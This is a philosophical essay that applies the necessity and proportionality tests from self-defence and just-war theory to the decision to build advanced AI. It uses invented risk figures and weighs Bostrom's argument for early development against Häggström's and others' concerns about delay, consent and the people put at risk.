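Building advanced AI could be better than doing nothing and still fail the necessity test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that other dangers have a 0.2 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each year, and that general AI would end those dangers if it didn't destroy us first. If we built it now, it would have a 10 per cent chance of destroying us. Each year of safety research before we built it would cut that risk by a tenth.

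| Option | Risk from the AI | Chance that humanity survives the century |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing about the other dangers | None | 82% |
| Build general AI now | 10% | 90% |
| Build it in 15 years | 2% | 95% |

Building AI now is better than doing nothing, but waiting is better still, so building it now is unnecessary. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the AI's risk falls to about 2 per cent, because another year of research would remove less danger than another year of exposure to other dangers would add. If safety research achieved nothing, or if the other dangers were much greater, building AI now could be the best option.

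Ordinary precautions might also reduce the other dangers. If they halved those dangers, humanity's chance of surviving the century without AI would rise to about 90 per cent. Building AI now would give the same chance of survival, but it would impose a 10 per cent risk of extinction that the precautions do not.

The longtermist argument compares developing advanced AI with never developing it. Its supporters respond to proposals for a pause by arguing that pausing makes permanent stagnation more likely. This justifies counting the risk that a pause never ends, but not treating every pause as permanent. In the table, waiting 15 years would remain the better option even with a small chance of never building AI.

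The necessity condition doesn't require that nothing else would work. Lazar's defender may shoot an attacker even though disarming her would have a 0.5 chance of saving him. Likewise, someone who defends building AI doesn't have to show that vaccines, treaties and asteroid surveys are useless, only that relying on them would leave too much risk. Hassabis's remarks about climate change come closest to claiming that nothing else would work, since he gives a reason to think that one alternative, collective action, would fail. But he says that more technology is indispensable, and that technology could include specialised AI, built for one task or field, or technology that owes little to AI.

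### Filling in the comparison

We can now match the parts of Lazar's comparison to the claim about AI.

| Part of the comparison | Lazar's defender | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An attacker who is trying to kill him | Pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids |
| Option under test | Shooting her | Building general AI |
| Alternatives | Disarming her or doing nothing | Building it later, specialised AI, ordinary precautions, doing nothing |
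| People put at risk | The attacker, and sometimes a bystander | Everyone |
| Chance of success | 0.9 | The chance that the AI is safe and also removes the threat |

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke (2023) observes that a claim that something is necessary is incomplete until we know what it is necessary for. The alternatives to AI depend on the threat. Finding and deflecting asteroids, for example, doesn't help with a pandemic. A defender of AI can fairly reply that general AI might deal with many threats at once, so we should compare it with a package of separate measures. That package then has to include everything we could do with the money and talent that would otherwise go into building AI.

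The threats on the list must also exist without the AI. If AI makes biological attacks easier and then helps defend against them, it reduces risk, compared with not building it, only if the risk falls below its original level. Developers often reply that others will build it anyway, so the alternative is AI built by someone else.

AI succeeds only if it avoids causing a catastrophe and prevents one that would otherwise have happened. Aaronson estimates that the AI race is about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it, or perhaps somewhat more likely. If the two probabilities are equal, building AI is not even proportionate, because a lesser-evil justification requires the harm prevented to be substantially greater than the harm risked. The case for building it depends on how much more likely the good outcome is, which Aaronson leaves open. He may also be counting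 benefits other than safety.

Hurka doesn't count economic growth among the benefits that can justify a war. If the same restriction applies to AI, other benefits such as learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions don't justify any risk of killing everyone. The longtermist argument avoids the restriction by treating the loss of a wonderful future as a catastrophe to be averted. But it is controversial whether failing to provide that future harms anyone, because most of the people who would have enjoyed it would never exist.

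### Threats without attackers

Philosophers developed the necessity condition for cases in which someone is attacking someone else. An asteroid isn't attacking anyone, and nobody becomes liable to harm because a virus is spreading. We therefore need a reason to think the condition applies to responses to these threats.

Uniacke argues that the requirement that war be necessary comes from a general moral directive to avoid needless harm in pursuing a legitimate cause, which also applies in many other situations. English law, for example, has a defence called necessity, which can excuse someone who breaks the law in an emergency to prevent something worse. A person might drive a badly injured man to hospital on an expired licence, but the defence would fail if a competent licensed driver had been available. In the trolley case, the engineer cannot justify turning the trolley towards one person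 if she could have stopped it with an emergency brake.

In Uniacke's most useful example, children are suffering from heat exhaustion in a locked car, and a passer-by can rescue them by smashing the window with someone else's valuable antique war club. If he also has a brick that would work just as well, using the club is unnecessary. If he has only a screwdriver, which is much less likely to break toughened glass, using the club may be necessary. The threat is the heat, and the club's owner has done nothing to lose his rights, but the passer-by still has to compare his options.

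Uniacke divides the test for force into two steps, asking first whether any force is necessary and then whether that much force is necessary. We can likewise ask whether reducing some risk requires AI at all, and then whether it requires AI as general and powerful as the systems the claim is about.

One objection, which Steinhoff defends, is that necessity isn't a separate condition but part of proportionality, so that an unreliable means is simply disproportionate. Uniacke replies that the two judgments compare different things. To judge proportionality, we weigh the club against the children, and to judge necessity, we weigh it against the brick. She also cites *Dudley and Stephens*, an English case of 1884 in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate the cabin boy. The jury accepted that the sailors would otherwise have died before they were rescued, but the court denied that the killing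 was the lesser evil. If that is right, proving that only AI could save us would not be enough to justify building it.

The dispute between Steinhoff and Uniacke matters little for the claim about AI, because both views require comparing AI with the alternatives. Steinhoff's view makes this comparison part of judging proportionality, while Uniacke's makes it a separate step. Someone could avoid the comparison only by judging proportionality solely against doing nothing and also dropping the necessity condition.

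A more serious difficulty is that Uniacke's directive may support a weaker condition than Lazar's. Using the club when a brick is available causes needless harm, because the extra damage achieves nothing. When the alternative is a screwdriver, she asks whether it is reliable enough, and treats this mainly as a prediction about what will happen. Lazar rejected thresholds of this kind, and a developer could use one to dismiss every safer alternative as not quite reliable enough to protect humanity. Ruling this out requires Lazar's further claim that harm is also needless when it achieves something, but too little to be worth it. His argument for that claim doesn't depend on anyone being an attacker. If anything, it is easier to accept when the extra harm falls on people who aren't liable.

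Someone might also object that the necessity condition protects people who are harmed to help others, whereas the people put at risk by AI are the same people it would help. Bostrom makes a similar comparison when he likens building superintelligence to risky surgery, with humanity as the patient. But a patient also has reason to ask about less dangerous treatments, so we still need to compare options. The objection does affect who may decide and how much extra risk is acceptable.

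Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electricity and cars. Nobody required their inventors to prove that there was no safer way to achieve the same thing. A developer could therefore defend AI like any other useful product, without claiming that it is needed. This position is consistent, but the developer could no longer appeal to AI's role in reducing other risks, and would have to justify a chance of killing everyone by the product's other benefits alone. If that chance is 2 per cent and eight billion people are alive, the expected number of deaths is 160 million.

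## Is the test stricter when the people harmed are not attackers?

Almost none of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have done anything to make themselves liable to be killed. Philosophers developed the necessity condition mainly for harm to attackers, so we need to know whether it protects other people more strongly, and if so, how.

McMahan distinguishes two kinds of proportionality. Harm is proportionate in the *narrow* sense if it does not exceed the harm to which the person who suffers it is liable. Harm to someone who isn't liable must be proportionate in the *wide* sense, meaning it must be the lesser evil. We can divide necessity in the same way, with *narrow necessity* applying to harm to people who are liable and *wide necessity* applying to harm to people who are not. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan uses these labels only for proportionality. His trade-off test of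 necessity is a single comparison that includes everyone an option would harm.

### Does unnecessary harm wrong an attacker?

Unnecessary harm wrongs a bystander because she has kept her right against it and nothing outweighs that right. An attacker is a harder case, because he has lost at least part of the right.

McMahan holds that unnecessary harm wrongs even an attacker, because nobody can be liable to it, which makes necessity *internal* to liability. He distinguishes liability from desert. If a man deserves to suffer, there may be a reason to make him suffer even when this helps nobody, but liability only settles who should bear a harm when someone has to. In one of his cases, a murderer must hold down a lever for several minutes to send a trolley towards his victim. She can give him one painful electric shock, but it won't save her because he has strapped himself to the lever. McMahan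 supposes that the man doesn't deserve the pain, and that it would neither deter anyone nor affirm the victim's dignity. Since the shock would then serve no purpose, McMahan concludes that the murderer can't be liable to it.

This shows at most that nobody is liable to useless harm, and unnecessary force can be very useful. A woman who shoots her attacker when she could have walked away does stop the attack. To extend the point to unnecessary harm, McMahan describes a man running at a woman with a meat cleaver. She has one bullet, and a shot through one leg would stop him, but she waits until one leg is behind the other so that the bullet goes through both. If she had fired a second bullet after the first had stopped him, that shot would clearly have wronged him. McMahan sees no moral difference between that shot and the extra wound from a single bullet. The argument works well when we can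 separate the extra harm from the harm that stops the attack, but less well for the woman who could have walked away, because in her case the attacker's death is what saves her.

On the rival view, necessity is a separate limit on what defenders may do, *external* to liability. Helen Frowe's *The Role of Necessity in Liability to Defensive Harm* (2016) defends a version on which an attacker can be liable to more than the least harmful means of stopping him, as long as the harm is still a means of stopping him. This seems to draw the line where McMahan's argument weakens. The attacker has no complaint if the woman shoots him instead of leaving, but he does have one about the second bullet, which does nothing to defend her.

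Internalism also seems to treat guilty attackers too much like innocent people. Firth and Quong object that if the victim could safely leave, internalism can't explain why it would be worse to kill a man who attacks because someone has drugged him than to kill a murderer, since it holds that neither is liable to unnecessary force. McMahan replies that the same harm can wrong one person more than another even if neither is liable to it. Suppose two reckless drivers each leave the road and kill someone. One of the dead had decided to sleep on the verge, and the other was walking well away from the road. The sleeper had taken a risk, so his driver wronged him less.

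Internalism seems to have the awkward consequence that a murderer may shoot back at a victim who uses unnecessary force. McMahan replies that a person can be liable in relation to one agent but not another. The victim can avoid all harm by leaving, so she wrongs the murderer if she kills him. A passer-by who could stop her only by killing her can't avoid harm, because either she or the murderer will die. It should be the murderer, who is more responsible for the situation. For the same reason, the murderer may not kill her to save himself, though he may injure her hand to make her drop the gun, at least if he can't then resume his attack. If she does shoot him, McMahan thinks she owes him partial compensation. These answers are coherent, but internalism loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

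McMahan also considers a possible exception, in which a slightly negligent man is about to cause an accident that will paralyse a woman. She can kill him, which is certain to prevent the accident, or use a harmless method with a 99.9 per cent chance of success. Killing him is unnecessary on the trade-off interpretation, but it isn't pointless, since it removes the last 0.1 per cent of the risk, so perhaps he is liable to be killed even though she ought not to kill him. McMahan doubts this, because the tiny gain doesn't justify the death. Most real choices between a safer and a more effective option are of this kind, so an internalist who accepted the exception would give up most of the view.

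### Quong's right to be rescued

On Firth and Quong's middle position, an attacker forfeits his ordinary right against defensive harm, which they call an agency right, but keeps his humanitarian right. Quong later based the whole necessity condition on a right to be rescued when the burden on the rescuer is no more than moderate. Joseph and Pummer illustrate this right with an attacker who trips and falls onto a trolley track. If his victim can pull him clear at no burden to herself, she must. Quong thinks a victim who can use either a large grenade or a small one has the same duty, because using the small one rescues three of her attacker's limbs.

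Steinhoff, in *Firth and Quong on Liability to Defensive Harm*, makes six criticisms of the earlier theory. The most damaging is that Firth and Quong give no good reason for thinking that people can forfeit their agency rights but not their humanitarian right. Quong's answer is that the right to rescue puts little burden on other people and is worth a great deal to the person who has it. That may explain why people shouldn't lose it easily, but it's less clear why even a murderer can't lose it. Steinhoff also argues that Firth and Quong haven't shown that unnecessary harm can ever be defensive, and so haven't shown that attackers can be liable to it as defence. This criticism is more convincing for the second bullet than for the killing of an attacker whose victim could have fled.

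Joseph and Pummer accept that attackers keep the right to be rescued, but deny that it explains necessity. In their main counterexample, Albert is trying to kill you, and Betty has fallen onto a track where a trolley is about to sever her right arm and both legs. You can press one of two buttons. The first stops Albert by severing his left arm but does nothing for Betty. The second stops him by severing all four of his limbs and, separately, moves Betty to safety. If Albert's only claim is to be rescued, his claim to keep his other three limbs is as strong as Betty's claim to keep hers, so you could press either button or toss a coin. But it seems clearly wrong to cut off three more of Albert's limbs to save three of Betty's, or even to save four.

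Some philosophers think that we have a stronger duty to rescue people near us than people far away. Joseph and Pummer also object that, on this view, if sparing an attacker were only a kind of rescue, a defender would be allowed to do more harm to a distant attacker in order to help someone nearby, which is hard to believe. They claim only that distance might affect duties of rescue without affecting the duty not to inflict unnecessary harm.

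The case of Albert and Betty also shows that the narrow and wide tests can both apply to the same person. Albert is responsible for the attack on you, so he is liable to the loss of the arm that stops it. He is not liable to the loss of his other three limbs, because he is not responsible for the trolley and is as much a bystander to Betty's danger as anyone else.

### Where the extra strictness comes from

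The simplest explanation of why wide necessity is stricter is that harm to people who aren't liable counts for more, as it does in Lazar's morally weighted harm. Suppose that one way of stopping an attacker harms nobody and has a 0.5 chance of saving the victim, while another has a 0.9 chance but is certain to kill someone. If the victim's life counts for 100 units, the second way averts 40 more units of expected harm to the victim. It passes Lazar's test if it kills an attacker whose life counts for 30, but not if it kills a bystander whose life counts for 100.

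Giving harm to bystanders the same weight as harm to victims is probably not enough. With equal weight, if the more reliable method put only the bystander at risk, the victim could impose up to a 40 per cent chance of death on her, which seems far too much. If harm to bystanders counted five times as much, the limit would fall to 8 per cent.

McMahan requires a lesser evil to be *substantially* smaller than the harm it prevents. This is a threshold rather than a weight, but it can have the same effect. *Justifying Harm* (Rodin 2011) notes that standard versions of the trolley problem assume that five lives must be saved to justify killing one person as a side effect. If the harm prevented must be five times the harm done, the limit on the risk to the bystander is again 8 per cent.

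A threshold makes necessity stricter only if it applies to every comparison between options. Suppose a hundred people will die unless we act. One plan would save 90 of them and kill 2 bystanders, and another would save 96 and kill 7. Compared with doing nothing, the second plan saves almost fourteen people for each one it kills, well above a threshold of five to one. Compared with the first plan, it kills five more people to save six more. If the threshold applied only to the comparison with doing nothing, we could choose between the plans by counting lives, and we would choose the second because it saves one more life on net. If the threshold applies to both comparisons, it rules out the second plan. McMahan's method also rules it out, because it treats each choice between two options as a question about proportionality.

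Rodin argues that liability and lesser-evil justifications depend on the same fourteen factors, including how likely the threat is, who is responsible for it, and whether a person intends a harm or only foresees it. But we count these factors differently for each justification. If fifty villains attack one person, she may kill them all if she has to, because we assess each villain's liability separately. Harm to bystanders adds up, and eventually so does harm to people who are liable. In McMahan's example of 500 soldiers guarding ten innocent prisoners, Rodin thinks each guard is liable to lethal force, but that killing all 500 would be too great an evil. McMahan instead thinks each guard's share of the responsibility is too small to make him liable to be killed.

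Whether the victim can be compensated also matters. If someone burns an acre of another person's land to stop a wildfire from engulfing five, the owner has a claim to compensation, so her right survives in another form. The dead cannot be compensated, and Rodin infers that the rules on killing civilians as a side effect of war should be much closer to the ban on killing them deliberately.

In one respect the wide test is more permissive. According to Rodin, the only benefit that can justify harming a liable person is averting the threat for which he is responsible. A lesser-evil justification can draw on a wider range of benefits, but not on benefits that come from the harm itself. In his example, a surgeon who drives through town at 200 miles an hour to get home on time can't justify the drive on the grounds that, if he kills a pedestrian, he can use the organs to save a patient. But if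 he were driving to collect his wife, also a surgeon, for an urgent operation, the life she would save could count in favour of the drive.

The wide test may also leave the agent less freedom to choose. Lazar allows a defender to choose a gentle but less reliable defence. But if people must bring about the lesser evil when they can, as Frowe thinks the engineer must by turning the trolley, they may not choose a merely acceptable option. This would make the wide test more demanding for the agent, but it wouldn't give bystanders more protection, because it can require the engineer to kill a bystander.

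### Kill or Bruise

Even if harm to bystanders counts for more, a defender should sometimes harm a bystander rather than the attacker. In McMahan's case Kill or Bruise, a highly culpable man will kill an innocent woman unless she either kills him or incapacitates him without harming him, in a way that gives a bystander a painful bruise. She ought to bruise the bystander, even though the bruise has only a lesser-evil justification, whereas killing the man seems to have a liability justification.

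If bruising the bystander is morally better, killing the attacker is unnecessary. If nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm, the attacker was never liable to be killed, so McMahan doesn't conclude that a lesser-evil justification can defeat a liability justification. An externalist would say that the attacker is liable but that killing him would still be wrong. On both views, the woman should bruise the bystander rather than kill the attacker.

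Weighting harms by who suffers them can explain both this verdict and the earlier one, that a defender should break an attacker's arm rather than a bystander's finger. The table assigns each injury an invented value, then multiplies it by 0.3 if the victim is an attacker and by 5 if the victim is a bystander.

| Injury | Unweighted harm | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's broken arm | 10 | 3 |
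| Bystander's broken finger | 2 | 10 |
| Attacker's death | 100 | 30 |
| Bystander's bruise | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Breaking the attacker's arm is better than breaking the bystander's finger, but bruising the bystander is better than killing the attacker. Wide necessity is therefore stricter because a given harm is harder to justify when it falls on a bystander, but not every harm to a bystander is worse than every harm to an attacker. We also can't apply the two tests one after the other, because whether it is necessary to kill the attacker depends on what the alternative would do to the bystander.

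### Is anyone liable to the risks of AI?

An AI catastrophe could kill people who have nothing to do with the threats that AI is meant to avert. Someone might reply that many people share responsibility for those threats, for example by contributing to climate change. Frowe denies that people who don't pose a threat can be liable to defensive harm. *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, an essay on her work, argues instead that some bystanders can be morally responsible for threats and so become liable.

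Even if the essay is right, this doesn't help the case for AI much. Rodin imagines a sheriff who campaigns on a promise to kill the mayor. He doubts that a citizen who wanted the mayor dead and voted for the sheriff would be liable to be killed to defend the mayor. A person whose car contributes a little to climate change is much less responsible than that voter. Liability also depends on the threat, as it did for Albert, so the driver's emissions wouldn't make her liable to risks imposed to prevent pandemics. Small children aren't responsible for any of these threats.

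According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold a broader view of liability. They think people are liable to any burden they have a duty to bear, even if they have done nothing wrong, as they are liable to pay taxes. A defender of AI could then say that everyone has a duty to accept a small risk to make the world much safer. But it would be odd if people had a duty to bear a risk that could easily be reduced without losing the benefit, so the defender would still have to compare AI with its alternatives.

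### Surgery without a single patient

The best reason for relaxing the wide test is that AI may also help the people it endangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease might die during surgery, but without it the disease will kill him within months. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. Advanced AI might cure ageing and most diseases, and reduce other threats to civilisation.

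His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building AI now would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it killed everyone satisfied

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means a chance below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

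This calculation compares building AI immediately with never building it, so it bears on proportionality. Bostrom then compares different launch dates, which is closer to a test of necessity. Waiting allows more safety research, but people die in the meantime. He finds the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He considers only the interests of existing people, and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

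People have less to complain about when someone endangers them partly for their own benefit, as in the surgery analogy. McMahan imagines that some members of group A will suffer harm unless a third party intervenes. The intervention will have a smaller harmful side effect, which can fall either on some members of A or on the same number of people in group B, who were never in danger. He thinks the intervention wrongs its victims in either group, but wrongs those in A less, because each could see it as being for her sake. If so, a risk should count for less when it falls on expected beneficiaries than when it falls on outsiders. That could justify a larger risk, but not an unnecessary one, because someone who expects to benefit from AI has just as much reason as anyone else to want the safest way of getting those benefits.

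The analogy is weaker when people benefit unequally. Suppose that AI would either kill everyone immediately or add 20 years to everyone's life. An old woman with 5 years left gains, on average, if the risk is below 80 per cent. A girl with 70 years left gains only if it is below about 22 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, the woman's life expectancy rises from 5 years to 17.5, while the girl's falls from 70 to 63. The average for the two rises, but nobody would recommend an operation to the girl because it would help the woman. The girl's expected loss of seven years needs a lesser-evil justification. If success gave everyone 1,400 years, the girl would gain at any risk below 95 per cent. Whether everyone gains therefore depends largely on how far AI could extend lives and whether everyone would get the treatment.

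Bostrom says that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch of advanced AI than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving priority to the worst off would probably shorten the best delay before launch. That priority is a good reason to give an old woman a medicine before a girl. It's a weaker reason to impose a risk of death on the girl, because she has a right not to be put at that risk and the woman may have no comparable right to the medicine.

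### What consent changes

Häggström's main complaint in his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström had already insisted in his 2025 paper that people must give informed consent to a risk of this kind. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even Häggström thinks is too much, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

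Häggström expects that most people would refuse the bargain Bostrom describes, radical life extension in exchange for a risk of killing everyone, even if the risk were 1 per cent. They may care about future generations, which Bostrom leaves out, or they may not value a thousand-year life as highly as his models assume. Bostrom allows that people can misunderstand their own interests. Häggström isn't opposed to all paternalism, but he rejects imposing a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone to give people radical life extension, a risk that is acceptable in some of Bostrom's models.

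Someone who consents to a risk gives up her complaint against it. A patient who agrees to an operation allows the surgeon to expose her to its dangers, so he doesn't have to show that they are the lesser evil. She may even choose a riskier operation over a safer one for a faster recovery. But she can consent only for herself. If most of the patients on a ward voted for surgery, the surgeon still couldn't operate on the others. A majority vote for advanced AI would likewise leave the minority's rights intact, and the wide test would still apply to the risks they face, and to those faced by children too young to consent. Häggström's proposal makes more sense as a rule about who may decide for everyone than as a way of obtaining everyone's permission.

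Governments impose some risks on people who object to them. Rodin discusses a planner who knows that a new road will lead to fatal accidents. Several considerations help to justify building it. The planner doesn't intend the deaths, the road is only a remote cause of them, drivers choose to use it knowing the risks, and the people who bear those risks also benefit. In a democracy, they can influence how the risks and benefits are balanced, which supplies an element of consent. Someone defending AI could appeal to its benefits and argue that developers would be only a remote cause of whatever their systems did. But people can't opt out of an AI catastrophe as they can opt out of driving, most of them can't vote in the countries where the leading developers work, and nobody could compensate the victims if everyone died.

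Informed consent also requires a comparison with the alternatives. A surgeon who knows of a safer operation doesn't obtain informed consent by telling his patient that she must choose between a dangerous operation and death. Likewise, people couldn't give informed consent to advanced AI as a way to avoid dying of old age or in a pandemic unless they knew what waiting longer, or using less dangerous technology, might achieve.

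## How much must a defender give up to use a less harmful option?

A defender must often give something up to use a less harmful option. Running away may mean abandoning her home, and wrestling with an attacker instead of shooting him may leave her injured or lower her chance of survival. Under Lazar's test in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, these losses count against the gentler option, but the test gives little help in judging whether she must accept a particular loss, and McMahan's default method gives more.

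### A bruise or two broken legs

McMahan explains the method with a case he calls Kill or Allow Bruising. A highly culpable man is trying to kill a woman. She can kill him and escape unharmed, or she can incapacitate him without hurting him, in which case his attack will leave her with a painful bruise.

She clearly doesn't have to let him kill her, so we set submission aside and take the gentler defence as the default. That defence would leave her alive with a bruise, so killing the man would only spare her the bruise. Killing him for that would be disproportionate, so it is unnecessary.

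Both defences would save her life, so saving her life is no reason to choose the more harmful one. Killing him would look easy to justify if we compared it with submission instead, because then saving her life would count in its favour.

A would-be murderer may have less claim to be spared than a man who only wants to bruise someone, but on McMahan's view he is not always liable to be killed. In another of McMahan's cases, a malicious man believes that a woman has haemophilia and that a hard pinch will kill her in agony. In fact she is healthy, and the pinch will hurt for a moment. She knows this, but she can stop him only by killing him. McMahan thinks she clearly may not. The man's intent to murder may make him liable to more harm than an ordinary malicious pincher, but not to death.

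Now suppose that if the woman in the first case incapacitates her attacker, he will still be able to break both her legs. May she kill him to prevent this, given that he is culpably trying to murder her? McMahan leaves this open, saying only that killing him is necessary if it would be proportionate. Many people would probably say it is proportionate, given how serious the injuries are and that he is trying to murder her. Even so, she may choose to incapacitate him and accept the broken legs.

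We can use the method to work out what raises or lowers the limit, but not exactly where it lies between a bruise and two broken legs. A woman must accept more to spare a slightly negligent man than to spare a murderer, which is why McMahan thinks she should accept a 0.1 per cent chance of paralysis rather than kill the negligent man. She must presumably accept even more to spare a bystander. On Quong's view, by contrast, her duty to spare an attacker never requires more than a moderate sacrifice, however much harm a larger one would prevent.

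### Standing one's ground

In another of McMahan's cases, a woman can kill her attacker or retreat safely and call the police, who will subdue him without harming him. She gives up nothing by retreating, so killing him is unnecessary. Florida law has not required retreat in such cases since 2005. It allows people to use lethal force against anyone they reasonably believe to threaten them with serious harm, even if they don't believe that force is necessary. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, many other states have followed. Under such laws, someone who could avoid a confrontation by crossing the road has no legal duty to do so.

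Having to cross the road is a burden, but killing someone to avoid it would be grossly disproportionate. The law's supporters might reply that right should never yield to wrong, but defenders make mistakes about who is in the wrong. Much of the debate about the law followed the death of Trayvon Martin, who posed no threat when George Zimmerman shot him in Sanford, Florida, in 2012. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that a right to walk on one's preferred side of the road can't outweigh the right of innocent people not to be killed.

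Statman offers a better reason for standing one's ground. He argues that an attacker threatens his victim's honour, or moral standing, as well as her body, because he treats her as an object he may use. So she loses something even if she retreats safely. This explains a case that is otherwise difficult for the necessity condition. A woman being raped can break her attacker's wrist, but nothing she does will stop the rape. It seems wrong to say that she may not break it.

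Frowe accepts that defending one's honour can justify harm, but less harm than defending one's life, because she thinks treating someone as a person one may kill is very bad but not as bad as killing her. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that defending honour could justify breaking an attacker's wrist, but not blinding, paralysing or killing the attacker. Frowe also doubts that a victim may injure her attacker the next day, when the threat to her honour has passed.

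*Necessity and Liability*, an essay from the 2015–16 Oxford Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics, raises three objections to the honour-based case:

- It isn't clear when the threat to honour begins. If it begins only when the physical harm does, a woman who retreats in time escapes both. If it begins earlier, her attacker has already violated her honour, so harming him restores it rather than defending it, which Frowe's limit was meant to exclude.
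- Honour justifies too little to support killing. If a person would give up a month of life to avoid a broken leg, and honour justifies breaking the attacker's leg, then killing him still wrongs him about as much as killing him a month later would.
- If the point is to express that the victim is not an object, it isn't obvious why she has to hurt anyone. Gandhi's followers asserted their dignity by refusing to fight back against British soldiers during the Salt March.

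The objection about timing is the weakest, because an attack can go on threatening someone's honour after it has begun. But even if the appeal to honour can be defended against all three objections, it makes little difference to the duty to retreat. A woman who could safely leave might be justified in breaking her attacker's leg, but not in killing him.

### Risks to soldiers

Soldiers can often protect civilians only by endangering themselves. Michael Walzer's best-known example is Frank Richards, a soldier in France who had to throw grenades into cellars where German soldiers might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case civilians were inside, although any Germans could then come out shooting. Walzer thinks Richards did what a moral man ought to do, not more than duty required.

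The default method supports Walzer under some assumptions. Suppose there is one chance in ten that a family of three is in the cellar, and that shouting a warning adds 2 per cent to the soldier's chance of being killed. Throwing the grenade without a warning would then kill 0.3 civilians on average and prevent 0.02 soldier deaths. He should shout even if his life counts for several times as much as a civilian's. If the chance that the family was there were one in a thousand, he could reasonably stay silent.

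McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, discusses Israeli operations that appeared to reduce the risks to Israeli soldiers even when this foreseeably increased the harm to Palestinian civilians. More than a thousand Palestinians died, and most observers agree that the majority were civilians. Ten Israeli soldiers died, four of them from friendly fire. To judge how much risk the soldiers should have accepted, we would also need to know how many civilian lives tactics less dangerous to civilians would have saved, and how many more soldiers would have died.

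Lazar argues that uncertainty should make soldiers accept more risk than ordinary defenders. Someone who fights off an unprovoked attacker can be fairly sure that the attack is unjustified, that her attacker's interests count for less than hers, and that stopping him will end the threat. A soldier usually can't be sure of any of this. The more he doubts it, the more weight he should give to the harm he inflicts and the less to the harm he averts, and in the extreme case he should surrender.

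Lazar thinks this standard would rule out almost all killing in war, and concludes that war must have a more permissive standard. McMahan holds that the same principles govern self-defence and war, and that war only makes them harder to apply. Lazar's argument is persuasive only if we are already confident that many wars are justified. Someone who isn't could accept the stricter standard and conclude that soldiers should fight less often, or accept more risk to themselves when they do.

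Even if soldiers' lives matter no more than civilians' lives, an army has a reason to protect its soldiers, because losing them may leave it unable to protect the people it is fighting for. When those people are the civilians its tactics endanger, they may have reason to accept some of the risk themselves, like the expected beneficiaries in McMahan's example of groups A and B.

### Choosing for someone else

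Richards risked his own life, but someone who defends another person usually decides how much that person will suffer. As McMahan suspects, someone with a duty to defend the woman whose legs are at risk is probably not permitted to let them be broken to spare the attacker's life, at least if killing him would be no worse for the defender than incapacitating him.

The best explanation is that the victim is entitled to give up her own protection. She may choose to have her legs broken rather than kill a man, but a rescuer who makes that choice without asking gives up protection that belongs to the victim. A rescuer may still leave the victim to suffer a harm that she would have had to accept anyway. For example, the rescuer shouldn't kill the attacker to save the victim from a bruise, even if the victim begs her to. So a rescuer has less freedom than the victim only when the gentler defence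 is optional for the victim.

This matters for governments and companies that decide about AI. A sick person may say that she would rather die than have anyone take a risk for her sake, but a government can't simply make that choice for her. It needs a better reason for delaying a cure than its own scruples, such as protecting other people from a large enough danger.

### What a delay costs

Even if building advanced AI more slowly would be safer, its benefits would come later or not at all. We can treat the slower path as the default and ask whether the extra risk of going faster would be proportionate to the benefit of avoiding the delay.

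Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of eight billion people. If we assume, very optimistically, that AI would eventually prevent all of these deaths, then a year's delay would let that many more people die. If all deaths count equally, we should wait another year only if this lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point. If deaths caused by AI count five times as much as deaths we fail to prevent, a reduction of about 0.16 of a point is enough.

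In the earlier example, the risk from AI started at 10 per cent and fell by a tenth each year. Ignoring every other consideration, we should wait 3 years if all deaths count equally and 18 years if deaths caused by AI count five times as much as others. Since the people at risk also stand to benefit, the right weight is probably between one and five.

Some of Bostrom's own observations support giving more weight to the risk. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. On average they would neither gain nor lose years, so people who refuse must care more about losing the years they expect to live than about gaining extra ones.

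How much we give up for safety by waiting also depends on when we wait. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after developers have a system capable of general intelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress. A pause at that point would add a lot of safety for each life lost to delay, so he often favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly afterwards.

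Other medical progress also reduces the harm of waiting. In one of Bostrom's examples, we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, without full deployment of general AI. Waiting 50 years would then expose people to less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. Such a breakthrough might come from ordinary research or specialised AI. Anyone who argues for moving quickly on AI for patients' sake should therefore compare that with a delay during which we spend much more on medicine.

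### Developers, patients and the poor

Developers that delay lose revenue and may lose their lead over competitors. These losses can't justify much risk to other people. Rodin's surgeon couldn't justify speeding for the sake of a valuable contract, just as he couldn't justify it to get home on time. Revenue may reflect benefits to customers, but then we should count those benefits instead of the revenue. A developer's lead matters to everyone else only if a more dangerous competitor would take its place. Whether that would happen is a question about risk, which has to be assessed separately from the developer's losses.

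Bostrom mentions profit, glory and influence as idiosyncratic reasons some people might have for wanting AI sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* estimates that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. It describes these estimates as very speculative. These private motives are a reason not to let developers decide alone how much would be lost by delaying.

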